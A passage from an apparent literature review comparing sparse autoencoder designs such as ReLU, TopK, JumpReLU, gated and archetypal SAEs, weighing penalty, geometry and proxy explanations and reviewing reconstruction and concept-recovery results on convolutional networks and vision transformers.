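- JumpReLU combines two projections. With a threshold of 2 for every latent, subtracting the threshold and applying ReLU gives (1, 0, 0). A projection onto vectors of zeros and ones then records which latents are on, again (1, 0, 0). Multiplying this by the threshold and adding the two results gives z = (3, 0, 0).

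Training an SAE therefore means solving one problem inside another. The outer problem is to find the weights and dictionary that minimise the loss. The inner problem is the projection, which limits the codes the encoder can produce, so the encoder may be unable to produce the best sparse code for an activation.

The projection also determines where each latent fires:

| Design | Where one latent fires | Concepts it can isolate | Concepts it has trouble with |
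|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from all others | Those that lie between other concepts |
| JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | The same as ReLU | The same as ReLU |
| TopK | In a set of pyramids that meet at one point | Those that differ in direction and need similar numbers of latents | Those that differ only in distance from that point, or need more than k latents |

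The pyramids arise because TopK compares latents with each other. Without the offset c, doubling the distance of x from b doubles every entry of p and leaves their order unchanged. TopK then selects the same latents, so it distinguishes activations by their direction from b and not by their distance.

The number of latents a concept needs depends on its intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways its activations can vary. Some concepts in language models vary along a single line, while the days of the week form a circle and need two dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can use more latents for some concepts than for others, but a TopK SAE uses the same k for all of them. Gao and colleagues called a fixed k "likely suboptimal".

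The shape of the firing regions can't explain why gated SAEs beat ReLU SAEs on Gemma, which limits how far the theory applies here. ReLU and JumpReLU latents have the same firing regions, and a gated SAE with shared directions is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE. The advantage must therefore come from differences in the latents' values or in training, as the penalty view would lead us to expect.

BatchTopK also belongs with JumpReLU in this scheme because it uses a fixed threshold after training. It outperforms TopK on two language models, which may mean that varying the number of active latents matters more in those models than TopK's flexible boundaries.

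### Tests of the geometry theory

Hindupur and colleagues compared ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK with SpaDE, an SAE they designed to handle both difficulties above. SpaDE gives each latent a learned landmark and computes the activation's squared distance to each landmark. It then negates these distances, multiplies them by a constant, and projects the result onto the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to 1. Latents with landmarks near the activation get non-zero values, and the number of these latents can vary.

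Their first test used six round clusters of points in two dimensions, spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin and alternating between distances 1 and 3 from it. The three inner clusters lay inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so no straight line could separate an inner cluster from all the others.

They scored latents by F1, which combines the share of a latent's firings that fall in the right cluster with the share of the cluster it fires on. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, while SpaDE reached 1 on both.

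The second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's intrinsic dimension. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE varied their L0 between clusters and explained more than 80% of the variance in nearly all of them.

This matters for comparisons at equal L0. An SAE that used one latent per dimension would use about 48 latents on average across the five clusters. TopK with k = 48 would have too few latents for the two largest clusters and more than it needed for the other three.

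In a small transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, TopK needed different values of k to reconstruct different parts of speech well. The best SpaDE latents identified parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower.

The vision test used DINOv2 and about 15,000 images from ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE had the latents with the highest F1 in every class, with perfect scores for tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump. Scores for ReLU and JumpReLU varied between classes, which Hindupur and colleagues interpret as a sign that some classes are easier to separate with a flat boundary.

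This is weak evidence about SAEs as people normally use them. Each SAE had only 200 latents, fewer than the 768 numbers in a DINOv2-base token, so the dictionary was smaller than the activation vector, when it is normally several times larger. The theory's tests also treat concepts as mutually exclusive, though one photograph can contain a dog, a beach and a ball. None of the tests used a convolutional network.

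Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, apply the same reasoning to concepts that form continuous shapes. An SAE that treats concepts as directions can capture such a shape with a group of directions whose combinations include every point on it. An SAE that treats concepts as points uses points spread across the shape. For the loop of curve orientations in InceptionV1, the first kind of SAE would succeed if a few latents together spanned the plane of the loop, and the second if its latents marked a series of points around the loop.

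### Hierarchies and matching pursuit

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *From Flat to Hierarchical* about concepts arranged in a tree, such as "animal" with "dog" and "cat" below it. They start from earlier evidence that directions at different levels tend to be perpendicular, while directions at the same level can overlap, a pattern they call conditional orthogonality. An ordinary SAE encoder computes all its latents in one pass, so overlap between sibling concepts can make it activate the wrong latents or give them the wrong values.

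Their alternative, MP-SAE, builds its code with matching pursuit, a search method from signal processing. It starts with the whole activation, minus an offset, as the remainder r, and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the dot product of r with every dictionary direction.
2. Choose the direction with the largest dot product.
3. Add that dot product to the latent's value.
4. Subtract the same multiple of the direction from r.

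After each round, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, so the next choice depends on what the SAE has not yet reconstructed. After T rounds, at most T latents are active.

The earlier example with three directions 120 degrees apart shows the benefit. When d₁ and d₂ were both present with strength 1, the one-pass encoder gave each a value of 0.5. Matching pursuit first gives d₁ a value of 0.5, then gives d₂ 0.75 because what remains after subtracting 0.5d₁ points more clearly towards d₂. Two more rounds raise the values to 0.875 and about 0.94. Only two latents are active, and further rounds bring both values closer to 1.

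Costa and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed feature absorption, in which the children's directions moved towards their parents'. Matryoshka SAEs kept parents and children separate but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both the parent-child structure and the sibling relations when siblings overlapped slightly or moderately, but not when they overlapped heavily.

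They also trained SAEs on the final layers of four pretrained vision models: SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT. MP-SAE had a higher R² than the other designs at similar sparsity on all four. Its dictionary directions overlapped more overall than those of standard SAEs, but the directions it used together on a single input overlapped less, as conditional orthogonality would produce.

The higher R² is not strong evidence of hierarchy, though. Matching pursuit corrects for interference between any overlapping directions, so it could improve reconstruction even on data with no tree structure. It also compares the remainder with the dictionary in every round, whereas other encoders make only one comparison. Costa and colleagues present MP-SAE as a way to study one kind of structure, not as a superior design, and they warn that it may work poorly for flat or categorical concepts.

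### An objection to the geometry view

The geometry view's claims about what a design can isolate apply to single latents. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, show that a group of ReLU latents can isolate concepts that a single latent cannot. Each latent divides space with one flat boundary, so requiring several to fire together can pick out a region. They prove that a finite group can isolate a concept if and only if no other activations lie inside, or come arbitrarily close to, the smallest convex region containing the concept.

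In one artificial dataset, other clusters surrounded the target. The best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.405, but seven together reached 0.887. On DINOv3 activations for photographs of tench, a fish, using five latents instead of one raised the F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. So a ReLU SAE may contain a concept that seems missing when we examine its latents one at a time.

The reply is that people want latents they can interpret individually, and the autoencoder's design still matters for that. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 concepts (ten image classes and five ratings from written reviews). With ReLU, 13 of the 15 scored best with several latents. Across both designs, 12 of the 15 scored highest with a single TopK latent. TopK can do this because competition from other latents adds boundaries to the region where each latent fires. Groups of ReLU latents also can't isolate a ring-shaped concept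 from something at its centre.

The objection therefore weakens the claim that a poorly matched SAE misses concepts altogether, but the geometry view can still explain why individual latents are easier to interpret in some designs than in others.

### The proxy view

1. Researchers train SAEs to find latents that they can understand and use.
2. Reconstruction error at a given L0 is a proxy for this, and a design can improve the proxy without improving the latents.
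3. On language models, the designs that reconstruct best are not always the best on more direct measures.
4. Whether the reconstruction gains carry over to convolutional networks would therefore tell us little about interpretability there.

Karvonen and colleagues come closest to this view. They regard a good reconstruction-sparsity frontier as "necessary but not sufficient", and their main example is the Matryoshka SAE. They also report that methods without SAEs do better on several of their benchmark tasks, so even the best SAE on such a task may not be the best tool for it.

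Gao et al. and Rajamanoharan et al. both support the second premise, although they promote designs because they reconstruct activations well. Gao et al. describe an extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1. It could have a separate latent for every possible activation and reconstruct everything perfectly, but it would be a lookup table that revealed no structure.

Hindupur and colleagues' two-dimensional test contains a less extreme case. When they allowed many active latents, TopK had the lowest error of the four designs. It did this by using two latents as perpendicular axes, which can describe any point on a plane but don't identify any of the six clusters.

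Chanin's tests support the objection that the more direct measures may be worse than the proxy. He also points out that noisy measures can hide real improvements, so finding no improvement in the latents doesn't show that there was none.

Reconstruction and latent quality sometimes improve together. Gao and colleagues tested whether single latents could predict the labels in 61 classification datasets, covering properties such as sentiment and language. TopK latents generally did better than ReLU latents, as they had on reconstruction.

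Supporters of the proxy view can answer that the direct measures also conflict with each other. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, raising L0 improved the classification results but made the latents harder to describe with short token patterns, so no single reconstruction score can track both. This is a good reason not to treat reconstruction as a measure of interpretability. Reconstruction is still relevant, though, because an SAE that leaves much of an activation unexplained may miss features that the network uses, however clear its latents are.

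### Where the views disagree

The penalty view implies that gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs should all have a better frontier than ReLU SAEs on a convolutional network, even if the difference is small. On the geometry view, TopK's result should depend on how much the number of active features varies between spatial positions. A patch of clear sky may need few latents and a crowded street many, in which case TopK could do worse than JumpReLU or BatchTopK, and perhaps even ReLU. If JumpReLU improved on ReLU and TopK did not, both views could be partly right. If none of the redesigns improved on a well-trained ReLU SAE, that would be evidence against the penalty view. The proxy view is compatible with any of these results.

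The views also differ on which activation statistics matter. For the penalty view, they are the amount of interference and the strength of penalty that the ReLU SAE needs. The geometry view requires more information: the intrinsic dimensions of concepts, and whether flat boundaries, angles or distances separate them. Researchers would need to measure these geometric properties before comparing the designs, because afterward they could explain almost any ranking by assuming a suitable geometry.

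Finally, the views differ on whether better reconstruction yields better features. The toy case behind the penalty view suggests that it should, since a threshold that reduces false alarms makes a latent more accurate and easier to interpret. Under the geometry view, one can improve without the other, as happened in the test with six clusters. Under the proxy view, the link is unproven until researchers test the latents directly.

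## Tests on convolutional networks

Only two studies seem to have trained different SAE designs on the same convolutional network. Olson and colleagues compared ReLU, TopK and gated SAEs on a ResNet and found almost no difference in reconstruction. Fel and colleagues compared ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on ConvNeXt, but they tabulate each design's reconstruction score only for DINOv2, a vision transformer.

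### Reconstruction on a ResNet

Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on three image encoders: a ResNet, DINOv2 and CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. On each encoder they varied three things:

- the design, which was ReLU, TopK or gated;
- the size of the dictionary, which was 8, 16 or 32 times the length of the activation vector;
- the sparsity, with seven values of λ from 0.1 to 100 for the penalised designs and seven values of k from 4 to 256 for TopK.

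Every combination of these would make 63 SAEs per encoder. All of them trained on ImageNet for three epochs with the same learning rate.

Each SAE read one vector per image, and the main tests used the encoder's final layer. Olson and colleagues don't give the ResNet's depth, but a linear classifier using its vector reached 80.14% accuracy on ImageNet, which supports the assumption that this vector is the pooled one. The test therefore provides no evidence about spatial positions or earlier layers.

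On the ResNet, the relation between sparsity and error was nearly the same for all three designs and all three dictionary sizes, which Olson and colleagues call "extreme consistency". They plot the curves but give no table of errors for each design, so a modest gap could still exist. On Gemma, gated SAEs often needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs to get the same result. A gap of that size would shift a curve by a factor of two along the L0 axis, which is one step on Olson and colleagues' scale of k values.

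On DINOv2, a transformer, error also fell in a similar way for every design and dictionary size as more latents became active. The one difference Olson and colleagues point out is that TopK reconstructed unfamiliar images well. If the designs are hard to tell apart on a transformer too, the ResNet result may be due more to the experimental setup than to convolution.

The small amount of training data is one of two features of the set-up that could hide a difference between activation functions. Three passes over ImageNet supply fewer than 4 million vectors, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion for a one-layer language model. If the ResNet's vector had 2,048 numbers, as ResNet-50's does, the largest SAEs had 65,536 latents and about 20 distinct images per latent. An undertrained SAE may perform poorly whatever its activation function.

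The other is the choice of test images. Olson and colleagues measured reconstruction on pictures from outside ImageNet, including close-up textures and species photographs, to see how well SAEs generalise. The language model comparisons mostly tested SAEs on the kind of text they were trained on. A design could fit ImageNet better but lose that advantage on textures, so similar errors on unfamiliar pictures don't show that the designs had similar errors on ImageNet.

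### Are ResNet features trivial to reconstruct?

Olson and colleagues explain the ResNet results by arguing that the network, trained only on ImageNet, has features so specific to that dataset that reconstructing them is trivial. DINOv2 and CLIP have more general features, which made their SAEs harder to train at first.

An ImageNet classifier's last layer only needs to keep what separates the 1,000 classes. In the extreme case, it would discard everything else, and all pictures of a given class would produce the same vector. An SAE with 1,000 latents, one per class, could then reconstruct every vector with an L0 of 1. ReLU, TopK and gated SAEs could all learn this solution, and the ReLU SAE would need only a tiny sparsity penalty, so shrinkage would be negligible. A real ResNet is less extreme, but the closer it comes to this case, the less room a redesigned SAE has to improve on the original.

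The evidence for this explanation is weak, however. Olson and colleagues measured reconstruction error as the average squared difference per vector entry, without dividing by the variance of the activations. A ResNet with small activations would have small errors on this measure even if its SAEs reconstructed them poorly.

Unfamiliar images make this more likely. If the ResNet's features are specific to ImageNet, a picture of cloth or gravel may barely activate them. The resulting vector would be close to its baseline, so the SAE could reconstruct it with low absolute error while capturing little of what distinguishes the picture from others. FVU on ImageNet validation images would be a better test of whether the task is trivial.

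Even if the explanation is right, it concerns training rather than convolution. The ResNet differs from DINOv2 in architecture, training data and training objective, since DINOv2 learned without labels from a much larger collection. Olson and colleagues did not test a vision transformer trained only to classify ImageNet, which might be as easy to reconstruct as the ResNet, or a convolutional network with DINOv2's training, which might be as hard to reconstruct as DINOv2.

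### Classification from latents

Olson and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the SAE's latents and compared them with classifiers trained on the original vectors. They tested both on ImageNet's validation images and on four sets with the same kinds of labels but different images. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Test images | ResNet | ResNet, latents | DINOv2 | DINOv2, latents | CLIP | CLIP, latents |
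|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 80.14 | 78.28 | 83.23 | 83.84 | 79.67 | 81.85 |
| New photographs | 68.61 | 66.38 | 75.00 | 75.46 | 70.16 | 72.54 |
| Sketches | 28.75 | 25.37 | 62.18 | 63.38 | 53.50 | 53.83 |
| Hard photographs | 5.00 | 2.61 | 58.19 | 61.83 | 42.07 | 39.56 |
| Art and cartoons | 27.34 | 23.21 | 75.15 | 66.31 | 57.54 | 55.77 |

The ResNet lost accuracy on all five sets, while DINOv2 gained on four and CLIP on three. Olson and colleagues again attribute the ResNet's losses to its narrow training. That explanation fits the sketches and cartoons better than ImageNet's validation images, where the ResNet lost 1.86 points even though narrow training should do no harm. Despite its general features, DINOv2 had the largest loss in the table, 8.84 points on art and cartoons.

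Another explanation is that the ResNet had little to gain. Its training adjusted the final vector to suit a linear classifier for these 1,000 classes, so a sparse code could hardly improve on it and could easily lose information. DINOv2 and CLIP were not trained on ImageNet classification in this way, so rearranging their vectors could make the classes easier to separate. Olson and colleagues similarly suggest that the gains may arise because training the SAE on ImageNet first makes the classifier easier to fit. When they removed the sparsity penalty, the SAEs did about as well as the original vectors, so the wider code alone doesn't explain the gains.

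These figures don't compare SAE designs. All come from SAEs with λ at 0.5 and a dictionary 8 times the vector's length. The paper does not name the design, though a value for λ rules out a standard TopK SAE. It also does not give the L0 of each SAE. The same λ is a stronger penalty on a network with small activations, so the ResNet's SAE may have been sparser than the others. Olson and colleagues report that the choice of design made little difference to classification accuracy across the sweep as a whole.

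They also tried classifiers on the encoder's output before the activation function, and accuracy stayed high even for SAEs with strict penalties. We should expect this, because that output is a linear transformation of the original vector and can keep nearly all its information. The losses at high sparsity come from the step that sets most latents to zero, which is where the designs differ. A classification test at very low L0 would therefore be more likely to show differences between the designs than one at a mild setting such as λ = 0.5.

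### Reconstruction on ConvNeXt

Fel and colleagues' comparison is closer to the language model studies. They trained on spatial positions, making 50 passes over ImageNet. ConvNeXt's last 7 by 7 grid gave about 60 million vectors per pass. Each vector had 2,048 numbers, and the dictionary usually had five times as many latents. They trained ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at several levels of sparsity and plotted error against L0 for ConvNeXt and three vision transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP (which, like CLIP, learned from captions) and a standard ViT.

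Fel and colleagues use the plot to show that SAEs reconstruct better at a given sparsity than Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF, two older methods that also add up learned directions in non-negative amounts. In their text, they don't rank the three SAE designs against each other on ConvNeXt, which is the comparison that matters here, and their table of reconstruction scores covers only DINOv2.

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs clearly outperformed the ReLU SAE on DINOv2. With 2,000 latents, about 200 of them active, the ReLU SAE explained 83.94% of the variance, TopK 89.52% and JumpReLU 89.92%. Each redesign therefore reduced the unexplained variance by more than a third. No design had any dead latents, so dead latents, a confound in the Gemma results, can't account for the difference here. The pattern also matches SAEBench's results for language models at a similar L0.

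An equal gain on ConvNeXt would be good evidence that the redesigns also help on convolutional networks, but it would have to be measured there, not inferred from the DINOv2 scores. Those scores do show that Fel and colleagues' training method can reveal a difference between designs, at least on a transformer. Olson and colleagues' method showed little difference on either kind of network, so it is harder to interpret their ResNet result as a failure of the redesigns to carry over.

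The JumpReLU SAE may also have had unsuitable settings on ConvNeXt. Fel and colleagues used DINOv2 to choose the shape of the window for training its thresholds, and they set the window's width to 0.01 in all their experiments. They scaled every number in the activation vector to a standard deviation of 1, so a ConvNeXt vector had a typical length of about 45. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a width of 0.001 on vectors with a typical length of 1. Relative to vector length, the ConvNeXt window was therefore between a fourth and a fifth as wide, which would leave fewer examples for estimating each threshold. Fel and colleagues found that the window's shape had only a modest effect on DINOv2, but they report no such check for ConvNeXt.

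A student project at Stanford had a more serious version of this problem. It compared SAEs on a ResNet-50 version of CLIP and a vision transformer version, but used the transformer's settings for both. A worse result on the ResNet could come from the settings alone, so the project is weak evidence about convolutional networks.

### Recovering known objects

Fel and colleagues did publish scores for all three designs on a ResNet-50 in a test of whether latents match known objects. They made 12 sets of images, each with its own object category, such as gems, playing cards or flowers. Every image was a collage of four different objects chosen from 9 to 20 options. For each set, they trained an SAE on the pooled vectors of 2,000 images and tested it on another 2,000.

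The SAE had as many latents as there were objects in the pool, so a perfect SAE would have one latent for each object. Each object's score is the accuracy of the latent and threshold that best predicted whether the object was in the image. The table shows the average accuracy. It includes two older methods, PCA, which finds directions with uncorrelated values, and ICA, which finds directions with statistically independent values.

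| Method | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.8167 | 0.8047 | 0.8126 | 0.8223 |
| TopK SAE | 0.8150 | 0.8135 | 0.8289 | 0.8328 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.7988 | 0.8010 | 0.8131 | 0.8053 |
| PCA | 0.8291 | 0.7979 | 0.8062 | 0.8075 |
| ICA | 0.8370 | 0.8092 | 0.8243 | 0.8267 |

TopK's advantage seems to disappear on the convolutional network. TopK beat the ReLU SAE by 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points on the three transformers but trailed it by 0.2 points on ResNet-50.

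The differences between TopK and the ReLU SAE are too small and uneven across the separate sets of images to show that TopK works less well on a convolutional network. TopK beat the ReLU SAE on 8 of the 12 sets with each of ResNet-50, DINOv2 and ViT, and on all 12 with SigLIP. TopK's average on ResNet-50 was lower because it lost by a wide margin on a few sets, such as playing cards. On DINOv2, half of its average gain came from the flowers set alone.

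JumpReLU did worse than the ReLU SAE more consistently, on 10 of the 12 sets with ResNet-50. But it also did worse on 10 of 12 with ViT, so this isn't evidence of a problem with convolution either.

The networks differed more clearly in how well the older methods performed. PCA and ICA both beat all three SAEs on ResNet-50, and ICA beat TopK on 11 of the 12 sets. The choice between an SAE and an older method mattered more on ResNet-50 than the choice between ReLU and TopK. On each of the transformers, TopK had a higher average than both PCA and ICA. One possible reason for the difference is that ResNet-50's pooled vector is an average over the grid, so the vector for a collage may be close to the average of the vectors for its four objects. PCA and ICA assume that kind of simple mixture.

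The test also differs greatly from normal SAE use. Its dictionaries have only 9 to 20 latents, about a hundredth the length of ResNet-50's vector, so it can't measure how well a design handles superposition. The scoring makes every method look better than it is, because a latent that never passes its threshold counts as correct whenever its object is absent. If all objects appear equally often, such a latent scores 0.56 in a pool of 9 and 0.80 in a pool of 20. The three SAE designs scored about 0.8, so they may have learned only a little about which objects were present.

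### The archetypal constraint

The largest improvement in this test came from a change to the dictionary, which Fel and colleagues call the archetypal SAE. An ordinary SAE can learn any direction at all, including one that no activation comes close to. An archetypal SAE must build each direction as a weighted average of real activations:

d = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₙgₙ

where the g's are activations, and the weights a₁ to aₙ are non-negative and sum to 1. With only two activations, (2, 0) and (0, 2), the SAE could learn the direction (1.4, 0.6), from weights of 0.7 and 0.3. It could not learn (−1, 0), because no average of the two has a negative entry.

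Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster centres as the g's. The centres stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights. Cluster centres miss the most extreme activations, which limits the directions that their averages can represent. A relaxed version therefore adds a small correction, of length at most δ, to each direction. Fel and colleagues used this dictionary with a TopK SAE and did not change the rule for selecting latents.

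On ResNet-50, the archetypal SAE scored 0.963 in the object test and the relaxed version scored 0.960, compared with 0.815 for TopK. The archetypal SAE's error rate was a fifth of TopK's. The gains on the transformers were about as large, so the constraint does not help convolutional networks in particular. But these gains show that the test can detect a large improvement, and switching from ReLU to TopK or JumpReLU did not produce one.

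On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as TopK, with an explained variance of 89.34% against 89.52%. Its directions were also much closer to real activations. The average distance from a direction to the nearest activation, which Fel and colleagues measured as 1 minus cosine similarity, was 0.06 for the relaxed archetypal SAE, 0.45 for the ReLU SAE and 0.55 for TopK and JumpReLU.

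Fel and colleagues designed the constraint mainly to improve stability. On DINOv2, stability across two runs was 0.710 for the ReLU SAE, 0.542 for TopK and 0.539 for JumpReLU, so the designs that reconstructed better were less stable. The relaxed archetypal SAE reached 0.927.

That last figure may be misleading. Brzozowski and Chung blame a shared starting point, which Fel and colleagues' published code could produce. The code starts each direction at the cluster centre with the same number and sets all corrections to zero, so two runs that use the same centres begin with identical dictionaries. Fel and colleagues' theoretical limit on how far two archetypal dictionaries can differ doesn't settle the matter. For two runs on the same data, the limit is twice the largest size that the theory allows for either dictionary, so any two dictionaries within that size would satisfy it.

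### Matching the classifier's directions

Fel and colleagues also tested whether dictionaries contain the directions that a classifier uses. The last layer of an image classifier has one direction for each class, and an image's score for a class depends on how far its vector extends along that direction. For each class, they measured the similarity between the class direction and the closest direction in the dictionary, then averaged these similarities across classes. An average of 1 would mean that the dictionary contained every class direction.

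| Network | Latents | TopK | Archetypal | Relaxed archetypal, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 512 | 0.168 | 0.217 | 0.117 |
| ConvNeXt | 32,000 | 0.168 | 0.400 | 0.558 |
| ResNet-50 | 512 | 0.230 | 0.592 | 0.615 |
| ResNet-50 | 32,000 | 0.313 | 0.613 | 0.621 |
| ViT | 512 | 0.132 | 0.208 | 0.150 |
| ViT | 32,000 | 0.294 | 0.372 | 0.501 |

TopK's score on ConvNeXt stayed between 0.167 and 0.169 at all seven dictionary sizes from 512 to 32,000, while its score on ViT more than doubled. The ConvNeXt result is strange because a larger dictionary should give each class more chances of a close match. Even a dictionary of random directions in 2,048 dimensions would score higher as it grew, from about 0.07 with 512 directions to about 0.09 with 32,000.

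Dead latents could produce such a flat line. If most of the added latents never fired, they would keep roughly the directions they started with. Those directions would match the classes no better than random ones, so they would not replace the live latents that already scored 0.168. This is a guess, because Fel and colleagues report dead latents only for DINOv2, where TopK had none. If it is right, the larger TopK dictionaries on ConvNeXt had far fewer working latents than their nominal size, and a reconstruction test with them would be unfair to TopK.

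Another possible explanation is that the SAE learned parts of objects instead of whole classes. At a single position on a 7 by 7 grid, ConvNeXt may represent an ear or a patch of fur. The class direction for a dog breed could then be a combination of many latents and not closely resemble any one of them. In that case, a low score would not indicate a fault in the SAE, and adding latents might divide the parts more finely without bringing any latent closer to a class direction.

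The archetypal dictionaries did much better, but on ConvNeXt the gain depended on dictionary size and δ. With 512 latents and δ = 1, the relaxed version scored below TopK. On ResNet-50, the constraint had nearly its full effect with 512 latents. Those latents had to match 1,000 classes, so many classes must have shared their closest direction. A dictionary can therefore score fairly high without a separate latent for each class.

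None of this compares the redesigns with the original, because TopK was the only ordinary SAE in the test. The results are still a reason for caution about TopK, since the SAEs on ConvNeXt behaved differently from those on ViT. The test included no ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, so it can't show whether TopK's selection rule was responsible.

### Studies with a single design

Other studies of convolutional networks each trained only one kind of SAE, so they don't show which design works best. They do show how the original design behaves and what a redesign would need to improve.

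Sharma trained a ReLU SAE on activations at the spatial positions of a ConvNeXt-Tiny that classified 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. The SAE explained 99.78% of the variance, but this doesn't rule out gains from a redesign. Sharma doesn't report L0, and the sparsity penalty was so weak that the SAE may have kept hundreds of latents active. A TopK SAE with k = 32 might explain less variance than Sharma's SAE but far more than a ReLU SAE with the same L0.

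The latents weren't clean, despite excellent reconstruction. Sharma examined eight that seemed easy to interpret, including one for rear landing gear and one for the struts between a biplane's wings. Each had a main theme, but none responded to only one aircraft part. The landing gear latent, for example, sometimes fired on engines, and its 50 strongest activations all came from Boeing 737s.

Sharma then tested whether the classifier relied on these latents. Blurring the 3 by 3 block of grid cells around a latent's strongest activation changed the predicted aircraft in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random block. Setting the latent to zero at every position changed no predictions and lowered the score for the correct aircraft by only 0.098 on average, compared with 4.5 for the blurring. Sharma concludes that the evidence for each aircraft is spread over many latents and positions.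 The weak penalty may have contributed, since each latent contributes little when many are active. Repeating the test with a TopK SAE at a low k would show how much of the spreading comes from ConvNeXt and how much from the SAE.

In *SALVE*, edits guided by a single latent had much larger effects. *SALVE* trained an autoencoder with an L1 penalty on the pooled vector of a ResNet-18 that distinguished ten classes, and typically found one dominant latent for each class. It then weakened the classifier's weights in proportion to how much the chosen latent's direction contributed to each number in the vector. A strong enough edit for the "church" latent reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and barely changed accuracy on the other classes. The result held across ten training runs, even though the dictionaries differed.

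Several differences could explain the contrast with Sharma's result. *SALVE* used ten very different classes instead of 70 similar ones, and it could make its edit as strong as necessary, whereas Sharma could only switch a latent off. Unlike a standard ReLU SAE, its autoencoder also has no activation function in the published code, so latents can be negative and will rarely be exactly zero, which makes L0 nearly meaningless for it.

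On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, more of *SALVE*'s dominant latents were shared by several classes. The paper attributes this to the limits of a simple linear autoencoder with an L1 penalty, and recommends trying gated, TopK or JumpReLU SAEs on larger models and more varied data. This recommendation implies that the redesigns would help on a convolutional network, but *SALVE* did not test them.

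Some of the single-design studies don't rely on an L1 penalty. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) trained TopK SAEs with 16 times as many latents as input dimensions and k set to 32. It found that the branch with 5 by 5 filters had specialised in animals in most of the layers it studied. To prevent dead latents, it used the same direction for each latent in the encoder and the decoder. This could reduce TopK's advantage, because it gives the encoder less freedom, and much of the gain on language models came from better encoders. The 2026 study of patient-neuronal images used a gated SAE.

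### Which designs have been tried where

The table shows which studies have trained each design on the three best-studied kinds of convolutional network. Gorton's study split InceptionV1's curve detectors.

| Network | ReLU | Gated | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, one vector per image | Olson and colleagues; Fel and colleagues | Olson and colleagues | Olson and colleagues; Fel and colleagues | Fel and colleagues |
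| ConvNeXt, spatial positions | Fel and colleagues; Sharma | None found | Fel and colleagues | Fel and colleagues |
| InceptionV1 | Gorton | None found | *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* | None found |

The two InceptionV1 studies differ in much more than the choice between ReLU and TopK, so they can't substitute for a direct comparison of these activation functions. There seems to be no published comparison of BatchTopK or Matryoshka SAEs with ReLU SAEs on any convolutional network.

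*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs on pretrained vision models. Ranking these four would not show whether any improves on the original SAE design, which is not among them. The study also adds an L1 penalty to its TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, which reintroduces the pressure to shrink feature activations.

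The most useful missing result is a small one: a table for ConvNeXt like the one that Fel and colleagues made for DINOv2.

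## Tests on vision transformers

Vision transformers have nearly the same architecture as language models but learn from images. If the redesigned SAEs keep their advantage on vision transformers but lose it on convolutional networks, images alone can't explain the loss, and the architecture or the training must contribute. So far, the advantage holds for reconstruction and probably for agreement with labelled concepts, but researchers have hardly tested it on practical tasks.

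### Reconstruction at equal L0

The clearest numbers are still those of Fel and colleagues for DINOv2, where the TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had over a third less unexplained variance than the ReLU SAE. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2026) also found that TopK did better than ReLU on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 100 million patch tokens from the last layer of the ViT-L/16 version. At a fixed L0, TopK reconstructed ImageNet activations better than a ReLU SAE, with or without the Matryoshka objective.

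The comparison was fair to the ReLU SAE, because Beattie and colleagues tried 24 combinations of learning rate and penalty for it. Their TopK SAE apparently also used the Matryoshka objective, which somewhat reduced reconstruction accuracy on language models, so a plain TopK SAE might have done even better. They plot the frontier but don't tabulate it, so the size of the gain is unclear.

Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) give exact figures for a smaller version, DINOv3-B, in *Mind the Tail*. They also used 16,384 latents and 100 million patch tokens, but took the tokens from layer 11. They trained all their SAEs with the Matryoshka objective, using ten nested groups of latents, so even their ReLU SAE differs slightly from the original design.

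Besides measuring FVU, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, ran the rest of the network and applied a fixed ImageNet classifier. The KL divergence in the table measures how much the replacement changed the predicted class probabilities. This is the closest measure here to the rise in next-token loss on language models.

| SAE | L0 | FVU | Dead latents | KL divergence | Drop in accuracy |
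|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.1 | 6.75 | 0.60 | 6,331 | 2.87 | 0.51 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.01 | 150.69 | 0.22 | 2,773 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| TopK, k = 16 | 16.00 | 0.32 | 529 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| TopK, k = 32 | 32.00 | 0.26 | 472 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
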